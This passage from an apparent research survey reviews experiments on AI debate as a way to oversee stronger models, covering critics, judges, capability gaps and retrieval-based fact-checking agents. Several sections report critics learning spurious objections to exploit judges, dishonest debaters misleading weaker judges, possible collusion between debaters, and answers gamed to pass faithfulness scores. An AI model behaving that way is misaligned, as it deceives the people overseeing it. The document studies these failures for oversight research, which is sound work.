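Training also made Bob less willing to agree with Alice. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, much as the critic could in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but his reward was 1 minus Alice's, so he lost by agreeing with her. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. Instructions to argue against Alice led to the same behaviour. A critic that is helpful before training may therefore stop being helpful if it is rewarded only for defeating the proposer.

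Rebuttals helped when the judge was weak enough. The researchers prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weakened judge, a critique protected Alice's accuracy better than no critique, and adding her rebuttal protected it further. The rebuttal brought her accuracy almost up to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference, which agrees with the finding of Elasky and colleagues.

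Another experiment found that Bob's ability to recognise a correct solution did not mean he could convince the judge. When the researchers used the answer key to reward him for classifying solutions correctly, he learned to do it fairly well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

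No debater in this study could look anything up, so the gains came entirely from what the model could work out or remember. The instructions told Bob, and Alice in her rebuttals, that they had no search, calculator or way to run code, and told Alice not to write code in her solution.

### A study in which judge exploitation grew worse

Another training study from 2026, by Wells, Velja and colleagues, had a less encouraging result. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, a well-known and easier set of mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, they also used a weaker model as the judge and compared debate with a single-player baseline and with training on an answer key. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge grew worse during training.

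Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the problems were. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most MATH problems and judge most solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly a page of text, which artificially weakened it. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from one of the two teams, and the studies differ in several other ways, including the model and the training method. Both teams saw critics exploit the judge at some stage, and neither result suggests that an opponent alone is enough to prevent this.

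In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model wrote up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming problems, and they kept the one most likely to win. Without a critic, choosing among more solutions made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. With a critic, accuracy no longer fell, and a rebuttal raised it further. Optimising the critic in the same way brought small gains that were not statistically significant. But ten problems are very few, and Kenton and colleagues found that the critic's training does matter. In their preliminary trials, debate with a critic that did not learn alongside Alice worked no better than RLAIF, and they concluded that the two must train together.

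### Debaters with a calculator

Experimenters can also create a capability gap by giving the debaters a tool. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) did this with 100 school mathematics problems. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had no calculator.

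The benchmark measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by lying. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when an agent argues for it, and the false answer a probability of 0.6 when an agent argues for that one, the agent score difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. An oversight method that produces a larger difference gives a model more reason to be honest. Using this difference avoids having to guess how often a consultant would choose the wrong answer.

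The experiments used a squared-error version of this score, on which a perfect method would get 2. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a judge that answered alone and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. By the paper's formula, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% alone and about 85% after a debate in which both sides spoke at the same time. This gain is modest, comes from only 100 easy problems, and did not increase with extra rounds.

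Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues combine debaters with and without the calculator in these scores, so the scores do not show whether it helped truthful debaters more than deceptive ones. It probably did not help either side much, because the wrong answers were meant to contain errors of understanding. The researchers told the model that wrote them to avoid simple arithmetic slips, since the debaters would have calculators.

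A calculator would not expose such errors. In a made-up problem of the same kind, Ann buys four boxes of 12 pens and then loses five pens. The truthful debater calculates 4 × 12 − 5 = 43. The deceptive debater claims that five pens were missing from each box and calculates 4 × (12 − 5) = 28. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the judge can find the mistake only by reading the question again.

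## Experiments that change who the debaters are

In most of the experiments so far, Alice and Bob were copies of one model and differed only in the answer they defended. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* even defines judge accuracy as accuracy on debates between two identical copies. Experiments could change Bob in several ways. Bob could be a stronger model that reasons better than Alice about the same facts. Bob could be a model from another company, which might be no better overall but make different mistakes. Or Bob could be the same model as Alice but the only one with the August paper.

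### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rate models much as chess federations rate players. Each model gets one rating as a debater and another as a judge. A judge rated *J* wins against debaters rated *D* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)). The judge wins half the time if the ratings are equal, 64% of the time with a 100-point lead, and 91% with a 400-point lead.

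The researchers then compare these ratings with general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' answers. They expect skill at any such game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once extra ability no longer helps. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat. Results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both lines were mostly flat.

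A debater may still gain from being more able, even though the line is flat. Each rating comes from pairing one debater model with one judge model, so both sides of the debate get stronger together and their gains can cancel out. Kenton and colleagues found that the gains do not cancel completely, since stronger debater models made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies. If only Bob becomes stronger, nothing offsets his gain, which fits Anthropic's finding that a mismatch between debaters affected the verdicts considerably.

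Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters oppose each other. They set aside the possibility that two able models might instead use their extra ability to deceive the judge together, and the possibility that models argue better for some positions, true or not. Even with genuine opposition, they estimate that debate succeeds only 51.7% of the time when the system being supervised is 400 points more capable than its supervisor, which is only slightly more often than a coin toss between two answers would be right. Debate still does much better than their three other oversight games, which succeed 9% to 14% of the time.

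### Models that make different mistakes

A Bob from another company is useful if he is right where Alice is wrong, and Young's formula makes the value of debate depend entirely on such differences in knowledge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much models' mistakes overlap. Their measure, κ, is the agreement between two models beyond what chance would produce, divided by the most it could be:

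κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Alice and Bob each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 68 questions, 64 of them right and 4 wrong. If they actually agree on 84, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 12 questions, and Bob is right on only 8 of the 20 that Alice gets wrong, instead of 16. (For questions with more options, the full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

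Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If this continues, developers will gain less and less by taking Bob from another company.

The judge's resemblance to a debater may also matter. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% to 41%). The judges graded single answers rather than debates, in which an opponent might correct the judge's bias.

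*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, by Chen and colleagues, reports debates between different models about whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake. A judge that always sided with whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task. The potential reduction was largest for pairs of models from different companies.

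The researchers tried to achieve this gain with competitive debate, discussion aimed at consensus, and their proposed collaborative debate. In collaborative debate, each model supplies evidence the other has missed, concedes good points and supports its claims with quotations that a program checks. The table gives average scores out of 100 over ten runs.

| First debater, also the judge | Second debater | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
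|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did worse than the better model alone every time. Consensus did slightly better than the stronger model when the two were about equally good, but worse when GPT-4o mini was paired with the much weaker Mistral Small. Chen and colleagues found that a strong model would sometimes give up a correct answer to reach agreement. Collaboration did best of the three, though it improved on a single model by only two or three points and did worse than GPT-4o mini alone in one pair.

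The score in the table is F2, which is 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of reported mistakes that are real and *R* is the share of real mistakes that get reported. It favours judges that report many mistakes. If 60 of 100 responses contained a mistake, a judge that called all 100 mistaken would score 88. The published scores for one run of the mathematics task imply that, after competitive debate, the judge reported fewer mistakes but its reports were not noticeably more accurate. GPT-4o mini alone found 98% of the mistakes, and 66% of its reports were correct. After competitive debates with Llama, it found 64%, and 67% of its reports were correct.

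These results provide less evidence about weak judges, because the judge was the same model as one of the debaters and so did not face a pair of stronger models. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and most of these pairs don't meet that condition. The choice of judge also made a large difference. With the same two debaters, competitive debate scored 9 points higher when Llama was the judge than when GPT-4o mini was. The comparison between methods was slightly unequal, because the collaborative version skipped the debate whenever the two models already agreed. Competitive debate scored higher when it also skipped those cases, but it still scored below the collaborative version on every pair.

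### Letting the models settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and let the models end the disagreement themselves. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately, and the researchers keep only the questions that exactly one model gets right. In each turn, each model reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. If Alice and Bob had both read the August paper, the crux might be whether a result in younger patients can outweigh the overall counts. Each model then reconsiders its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The models stop when they agree or after five turns, and a judge then reads the exchange and answers the question. In the comparison debates, both models must defend their first answers to the end.

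The 620 questions come from three very difficult benchmarks. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, are much weaker than the debaters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Models | Judge alone | Better model alone | Two separate consultants | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |

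Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two models was always right, so a judge could have scored 50% by picking between their answers at random, and debate averaged 49.2%. Judges did better than in debate when the two models wrote their arguments separately, without reading each other's. Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive methods generally outperformed these separate consultants, but in their results debate did so in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

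The advantage of disagreement resolution also depended on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. With the weakest judges, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate, but with the stronger ones it was 3.7 and 2.8 points behind. The researchers left out the other pair because its judges hardly differed in ability. That is reasonable, but the trend therefore comes from one pair of models and 367 questions, and it excludes the pair for which disagreement resolution worked best.

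Jiang and colleagues think that strong judges can extract useful information from a conflict that would confuse weak ones. Another, simpler explanation is that the judge almost never overrules the models, so a better judge cannot improve the result much. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. This also means that the judge supervises very little. A developer who knew that Claude was usually the better model could have ignored GPT-4o and the judge and been right 64.4% of the time instead of 56.5%. GPT-4o was a poor check on Claude because it switched to the other answer in 86% of its moves.

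The models' confidence ratings also did little to show whether their answers were right. The ratings were high, medium or low, which the researchers counted as probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The average squared error for GLM-4.6 was about 0.07 when its answer was right and 0.54 when it was wrong. A model that always gave a high rating would get 0.06 and 0.56, so GLM-4.6 must have given a high rating nearly every time, whether its answer was right or wrong.

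The method assumes that the models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would be about as dangerous in a debate as in this method, but they did not test this, and there is reason to doubt it. In a debate, an honest Bob has to keep objecting, whereas here a dishonest Alice could persuade him, and the judge would see two models in agreement.

### People arguing before a model

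The economist Robin Hanson would replace the debaters with people. In *LLM-judged policy debates*, on the blog Overcoming Bias (2026), he suggests that language models already contain many of the details that experts know about a policy, but repeat the conventional view until somebody points out that the details conflict with it. He would therefore have two people debate a policy claim before a model. Each would write analyses of perhaps 2,000 words, citing expert sources, and the model would respond and revise its position over three rounds. Unlike the judge of the August trial, this judge would already have much of the relevant knowledge, and the debaters would mainly have to make it use that knowledge. Hanson offers a draft procedure but no results. One commenter expects such debates to become a contest in finding phrases that manipulate the model.

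### One debater with the document

Two studies of multi-agent discussion suggest that it matters which agents have which evidence. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) reports that discussion helped agents make forecasts when each had different evidence, but added little when they all had the same evidence. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies groups in which some agents have false information. With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than a majority vote, and on ethics questions it was worse for all three models. The misinformed agent disagreed more often, which gave it more chances to change the others' minds, but it was not unusually persuasive. Neither study includes a weaker judge who must decide which agent to believe.

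Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, come closer. One debater answers a question after reading passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and the other answers from memory. They read each other's answers and may change their own, and after three rounds a judge chooses between them. In one example, the question is whom Fez marries in *That '70s Show*. The informed debater has a passage that gives the right answer, Laurie Forman, but first answers Nina, a girlfriend mentioned in another passage. The uninformed debater answers Jackie Burkhart. In reply, the informed debater cites the passage about Laurie, and its opponent accepts it.

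When all the agents could read the passages, accuracy fell on all six sets of questions, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points. Hu and colleagues think that agents with the same passages accept them too readily. But each set had 500 questions, so a fall of 0.8 points is four questions, and two of the six falls were that small. The uninformed debater could also draw on its training. On 176 trivia questions whose answers were not in the passages, debate between the informed and uninformed debaters raised accuracy from 12.5% to 29.0%, presumably because the model had sometimes learned in training what the search had missed. All the roles used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

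Most importantly, both debaters could choose and change their answers. No published experiment seems to have fixed the debaters' sides, given a text to only one of them and made that debater defend the false answer half the time. This setup corresponds to the case in the August trial where only Alice has the paper.

Experimenters could run this test with the QuALITY stories, hiding each story from the judge. They would compare four conditions: both debaters have the story, only the debater defending the right answer has it, only the debater defending the wrong answer has it, or neither has it. A program would check quotations in every condition. With about 290 questions per condition, the experimenters would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy.

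Suppose the judge were right 90% of the time when only the honest debater had the story and 40% of the time when only the dishonest one did. If a coin toss assigned the sides, the judge would be right 65% of the time on average, slightly less than the 67% that Anthropic's judge scored without hearing any arguments. If the informed debater could choose its side, and chose the correct one nine times out of ten, the judge would be right 85% of the time. But a judge who always accepted the informed debater's answer would be right 90% of the time.

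The experimenters would also need to ask both debaters what they believe before assigning sides. A debater that has read the story usually knows when it is defending a falsehood, but one that hasn't may sincerely believe the wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a debater could argue as effectively as an opponent with the right answer. The experimenters could also tell only half the judges which debater has the story, to test whether real judges learn from the better-informed debater's silence, as judges do in the models of disclosure.

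## Fact-checking systems whose debaters search for sources

When experimenters give a story to one debater, they decide which participants have the information. Debaters that can search have to find information themselves, so what each one finds depends on where it searches and what it searches for. Several research groups have built systems with such debaters, mainly to check facts. Most are multi-agent discussions rather than debates before a weaker judge.

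### Searching between turns

Suppose Alice and Bob can search while they debate the August trial. Each first turns the claim into a query. Alice searches for the drug's name and "fewer hospital admissions", and gets three passages about the earlier trial with 300 patients. Bob adds "August 2026" to his query and gets the new paper's abstract, with the counts of 212 and 219. When they argue from these results, Alice learns from Bob's reply that there is a newer trial, so she searches for it and finds the sentence about younger patients. Bob reads that sentence and searches for the full table of subgroups.

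A debater's second query is often better than the first, because the opponent's reply contains names and figures the debater did not know to search for. This can help either side. Alice would not have found her misleading quotation without Bob's reply.

The basic technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers. The passages may come from the live web or from a fixed collection. To search a collection, the program usually converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and returns the passages closest to the query. A collection assembled in July cannot contain the August paper, but a web search may find it, along with inaccurate news reports about it.

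An earlier system, MADKE, searches only once, before the discussion starts (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Learning to Break*). It fetches passages from Wikipedia and Google and puts them in a pool that two agents share. Before each turn, each agent chooses up to three that look useful. The pool is meant to prevent what the researchers call cognitive islands, where agents with different gaps in their knowledge stick to wrong answers or give up right ones. With the largest model they tested, the pool raised the average score on five datasets by 8.1 points. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer gained little. The researchers think only larger models can pick out the useful passages.

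### One agent with a collection, one with the web

In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) let the agents search again in every round and give them different tools. One agent retrieves passages from a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other uses a web search service. Each search returns three passages. The agents classify each claim as supported by the evidence, refuted by it or impossible to decide from it. In the first round, each agent writes its query from the claim alone. In later rounds, it also receives the other agent's last answer and its own last query, which it can keep or change.

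In one example, the claim is about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in. The early queries returned only single-season figures, so the answer was that there was not enough evidence. A later query for his career total returned 1,860.

After each round, the system scores each answer for faithfulness and relevance. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's statements that, according to a model, follow from the retrieved passages. To measure relevance, a model writes questions that the answer could be responding to, and the score is their average similarity to the original question. The discussion ends when the agents agree and their answers score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. If this has not happened after three rounds, a judge reads the whole exchange and the average scores, and decides.

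The researchers tested the system on 200 claims from each of four datasets. The claims in FEVER and FEVEROUS are derived from Wikipedia, while those in FAVIQ and AVeriTeC come from real-world settings. The table gives average accuracy across the four datasets.

| System | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.0% | 58.4% |
| One agent with the document collection | 44.0% | 56.4% |
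| Debate without retrieval | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| MADKE (one search before the debate) | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0% | 74.0% |

With these tools, GPT-4o mini did better than two stronger models that answered without sources, GPT-4o (58.9%) and DeepSeek-R1 (66.1%). Its lead over MADKE is less certain, because it was between 1 and 5.5 points on individual datasets and the paper's confidence intervals extend about 6 points either side of each Tool-MAD score. With Llama, Tool-MAD's average lead over MADKE was 17.5 points, but MADKE was a weak baseline there because it did worse than Llama on its own.

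Apart from FEVEROUS, the largest gain over GPT-4o mini alone was 29 points, on AVeriTeC. The claims in AVeriTeC come from articles by professional fact-checkers, so a live web search may return an article containing the verdict unless the experimenters block those articles. A supervisor with a new question would not have such an article.

### What each part of Tool-MAD adds

Jeong and colleagues also ran the system with other combinations of tools. Averaged over the four datasets, GPT-4o mini scored 51.8% when neither agent had a tool and 61.1% when one agent had the document collection and the other had nothing. Giving the second agent the same collection raised the score only to 63.3%, while giving it web search instead raised the score to 71.0%. Two agents with web search scored 62.9%.

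A second agent with the same source added about 2 points, and a second agent with a different source added about 10. This fits Young's idea that the value of another debater depends on what it knows that the first does not. But searching with two tools also turns up more than searching with one, however many agents do the searching. Separating these explanations would require testing a single agent with both the collection and web search. The single agent in the table had only the collection, and it did worse than GPT-4o mini with no sources. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant or incomplete documents.

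Searching with a new query after reading the other agent's reply mattered much less. When the agents had to reuse the original claim as their query in every round, accuracy fell by 2 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS and 1 on AVeriTeC, and stayed the same on FAVIQ, a net loss of 11 claims out of 800. Removing the two scores lowered accuracy on every dataset, by up to 4.5 points on FAVIQ. On FEVER, accuracy rose until the third round and dipped slightly in the fourth.

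The system also answered medical questions. On MedQA, a set of clinical questions, it scored 77%, compared with 74% for MADKE and 58% for debate without retrieval. On PubMedQA, where the answer is normally yes, no or maybe, it scored 29%. That was higher than the other two but below the 33% or so expected from random guessing.

### When agents should search

Searching takes time and money, and a model that can already answer correctly may not need to do it. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules for when to search. Its system checks a long answer one claim at a time. One agent splits the answer into short factual claims, leaving out opinions and advice. Three more agents, with roles such as critic, scientist or news author, then speak in turn for two rounds and judge each claim true or false by majority vote. Each agent can read what the others retrieve.

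The paper does not report how many searches each rule used, but the rules limit the number. The table gives these limits for three agents, along with each rule's macro-F1, averaged over five datasets, when all the agents are GPT-4o.

| Rule | Searches per claim | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search when unsure, then discuss | 0 to 3 | 0.767 |
| Always search first, then discuss | 3 | 0.766 |
| Search when unsure; stop if all agree, otherwise everyone searches and discusses again | 0 to 3 if they agree, 3 to 6 if not | 0.757 |

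An answer with 20 claims would need 60 searches under the second rule, which always searches, and perhaps only a handful under the first, which searches only when unsure. The two rules have the same average score across the datasets, but always searching was 6 points better on Factcheck-Bench, which contains almost half of all the claims. If each dataset counted in proportion to its size, always searching would be about 2 points ahead overall.

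The third rule did worst because the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer in the first round, and the rule then ended the discussion before any of them could correct it. In one example from the paper, the claim was, roughly, that the MMR and chickenpox vaccines contain live but weakened viruses, which is true. All three agents first called it false because they judged the wording misleading, so the third rule would have ended the discussion there with the wrong verdict. In the second round, one agent changed its answer on the grounds that it had given too much weight to details, and the other two followed.

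Ning and colleagues also tried a jury of three different models, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku. It scored 0.5 to 1.5 points lower than three copies of GPT-4o mini on each of four datasets, because the agents misled each other more often. In Tool-MAD, by contrast, the agents benefited from having different sources.

### Documents that contradict each other

Searches often return documents that disagree. Some contain errors, and others only seem to disagree because the question is ambiguous. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the example of Michael Jordan's year of birth. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor with the same name. A third gives 1998, which is false. A good answer includes the first two years and leaves out the third.

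The MADAM-RAG system gives each document to a separate agent that sees no other document. An aggregator agent summarizes all their answers. The first agents read the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. Because a separate agent argues from each document, a fact that appears in only one document is less likely to be overlooked.

To test the system, the researchers built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with five or six documents each. They made the false documents by replacing the right answer in real ones with a plausible wrong one. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B got 32.6% when it read all the documents at once and 34.4% as a group of agents, a gain of 1.8 points, or nine questions. Two other models gained 3 and 5.8 points. On FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and some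 documents have been altered, the gains were larger, between 15.8 and 19.2 points.

Bad sources can leave a model less accurate than no sources at all. On FaithEval, GPT-4o mini answered 31% of the questions correctly without documents and only 21% with them. Wang, Prasad and colleagues took 200 questions from RAMDocs and added as many as three documents that supported a false answer. The score of a single model that read all the documents fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it stayed higher however many documents were added.

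Documents can lower a model's score even when they aren't false. In the medical test of *Learning to Break*, the passages came from textbooks, but many were irrelevant to the question. A single model, Qwen1.5-72B, scored 65.9% without the passages and 52.4% with them. Two copies of the model that could choose which passages to use, and discuss them, scored 70.9%.

### How much comes from the search

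Ning and colleagues measured the contributions of search and discussion by removing each in turn, with GPT-4o mini as the model. Without search, macro-F1 fell by 10 points on the BingCheck dataset and 11.5 on another. Without the second round of discussion, it fell by 7.5 and 3.5 points respectively. Search helped mainly with false claims. On BingCheck, the agents caught 76% of the false claims with search and 52% without.

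A better test of debate compares several agents with one model that has the same sources. Three of these systems allow roughly that comparison. The MAD-Fact figures are macro-F1 scores multiplied by 100, from the setting in which agents search when unsure. The single model in that comparison is SAFE, an existing system that does its own searches.

| Test | Model | One model with sources | Several agents with sources |
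|---|---|---|---|
| MADKE, FEVER | GPT-3.5 | 64.6 | 61.2 |
| MADKE, FEVER | Qwen1.5-32B | 66.4 | 64.6 |
| MADKE, FEVER | Qwen1.5-72B | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| MADKE, four sets of open questions | Qwen1.5-72B | 57.9 | 64.9 |
| MAD-Fact, five datasets | GPT-4o mini | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| MAD-Fact, five datasets | GPT-4o | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| MADAM-RAG, RAMDocs | Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| MADAM-RAG, FaithEval | Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 | 43.1 |

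Several agents check claims little better than one does, and sometimes worse. MAD-Fact's lead almost disappears with the stronger model. The agents do better on open questions and when someone has planted false documents.

Even these gains may not come from debate. In the MADKE comparison, the agents could select passages from the pool, while the single model had to read all of them. The researchers found that this selection was important, but a single model could select passages too. In MADAM-RAG, much of the benefit came from the aggregator, which added 19 points on FaithEval, while the extra rounds of discussion added 5.3. A model that reads each document separately, makes notes and then compares them might do nearly as well without debate.

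### What these systems can show about oversight

Unlike debaters trained to win, the agents in these fact-checking systems have no reason to keep defending an answer once they find that it is wrong. The instructions for Tool-MAD's agents state that the goal is "to reach a consensus with an accurate answer."

The judges also have little in common with overseers, so none of these results shows how a weaker judge would assess the debate. MADKE's judge only checks whether the agents agree, and MAD-Fact's judge counts votes. Tool-MAD's judge settles disagreements, but it appears to be the same model as the agents, and it reads the same passages.

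*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does assign sides. It retrieves arguments from 1,000 past debates, mostly to help a model argue well. In a debate on whether society should encourage Generation Z to "rectify" workplace culture, an opponent says that questioning authority causes disorder. To respond, the system retrieves an example of a technology company that improved through employee feedback. Experienced human debaters preferred its speeches to those of three other systems 76% of the time.

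But such a motion has no correct answer, so the study measures how well the systems debate, not whether the right side wins. One measure scores the facts in a speech for correctness, credibility and relevance. GPT-4o scored 0.226 without sources, 0.609 when the researchers only added retrieved material to its prompt, and 0.627 with the full system. Here too, retrieval accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

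These systems show that searching can give debaters facts they lack, which is the first thing the August trial needs. To learn whether a supervisor benefits, experimenters would have to assign the sides, let both debaters search and have a weaker judge decide. They would also need to compare the judge's decisions with those the same judge makes after reading a report from one AI that had done its own search.

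### Faithful but misleading quotations

Tool-MAD's faithfulness score measures whether an answer agrees with the passages the agent retrieved, not whether those passages are true or whether the agent left something out. Suppose Alice makes four statements about the August trial. Three are accurate details about the younger patients, and the fourth, that admissions fell overall, is false. Her score is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.7. If she drops the false statement and lets the judge infer it, her score is 1. Bob, who quotes the overall counts, also scores 1, so the score gives the judge no reason to prefer his answer, and a quote checker has the same weakness.

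Jeong and colleagues found that right answers scored higher on average than wrong ones on all four datasets. Such scores are useful when agents are trying to be accurate, but a debater trained to win could learn to write answers that score well whether or not they are right, much as debaters in other experiments learned to exploit the judge.

Bob can search for the table Alice left out, but he needs to realise it exists, and the search tool has to include it among the few passages it returns.

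### When both debaters find the same bad source

Suppose the first three results for the August trial are news reports that copied the same mistaken press release. Two agents that aim for agreement will both say that the drug worked. Their answers match their sources, so Tool-MAD would end the discussion after one round. Three reports also look like more evidence than one, although they contain no more information than the press release.

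Assigning sides would help a little here, because Bob would have to keep looking for evidence against the claim. But if a paywall stops his tool from opening the paper itself, he can only say that the reports might be wrong. Giving the debaters different tools makes them less likely to depend on the same source, but it does not help if the error has spread to both Wikipedia and the news.

Accurate sources can also disagree because they date from different times. One claim in the Tool-MAD tests was about the chief of police in Fort Myers, Florida. A web search showed that the chief had recently died, so the claim was no longer true, but the answer key still marked it as true because the key dated from before his death. An agent using an old collection could disagree with an agent searching the web for the same reason, and a judge would need the sources' dates to see why.

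### When no document has the answer

If Alice and Bob debate the August trial in July, no search can find the results, because nobody has published them yet. The tools will probably still return something, such as passages about the earlier trial. Those passages are accurate and close to the topic, so they could easily score well for faithfulness and relevance.

Agents in Tool-MAD can answer that there is not enough evidence, while MAD-Fact's agents have to choose true or false. In a debate with assigned sides, a judge may favour Alice simply because she is the only one with something to quote.

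Letting the judge answer "not enough evidence" would avoid that, but judges could overuse this answer. The agents in the Mel Ott example gave it even though the total was on the web, and they had asked for the wrong figure. Jeong and colleagues report that debate without retrieval often ended in the same answer when evidence was scarce. After a failed search, neither the debaters nor the judge can easily tell whether the answer does not exist yet or a better query would have found it.

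## Studies in which the judge can check claims against a source

In the fact-checking systems, the debaters searched and the judge, if there was one, read what they found. A judge could also check the debaters' claims against a source directly. In the August trial, a judge who looked in the right place in the published paper would see whose counts are right. Few debate experiments let the judge check sources, but many studies have people check a single AI's answers with the help of search results, explanations or both.

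### Debates about invented worlds

In 2026 an independent researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their states, political systems and history. No model could know these worlds from its training. The researcher then generated 106 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. To answer a question, a debater had to combine several facts from the description.

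One question is whether the Keth Blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The right answer is "strengthened". The blockade pushed the Compact into smelting iron, and within six years it was producing more iron than it had ever produced bronze, while the Confederacy lost 60% of its income from tolls. The dishonest debater argues that the Compact lost its supply of tin and had to develop an inferior substitute for bronze at great cost.

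Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates of three rounds each. Both debaters had the description. The judge saw only the transcript but could put a fixed number of questions to a fact-checker, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B that had the description. The judge could ask only whether the description supported a particular assertion, and the checker could answer yes, no, or that the description did not address it. The judge was either Llama 3.3 70B or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and each ruled on the same transcripts with different numbers of questions. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

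| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. The 70B judge got 6 of the 318 debates wrong without asking anything and 28 wrong when it could ask one question. The 8B judge has no result with 20 questions because the text became too long for it to process.

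### How a check can mislead

The researcher then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with checks. Most of these mistakes had one of two causes.

About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes came from the checker wrongly denying a true or nearly true claim that the judge had picked from the honest debater's argument. In one case, the judge asked whether the description stated that a state called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The description said that the Directorate had paid, but not whether there was a dispute. The checker should have answered that the description did not address this, but it said no, which made the honest debater seem to have invented the payment.

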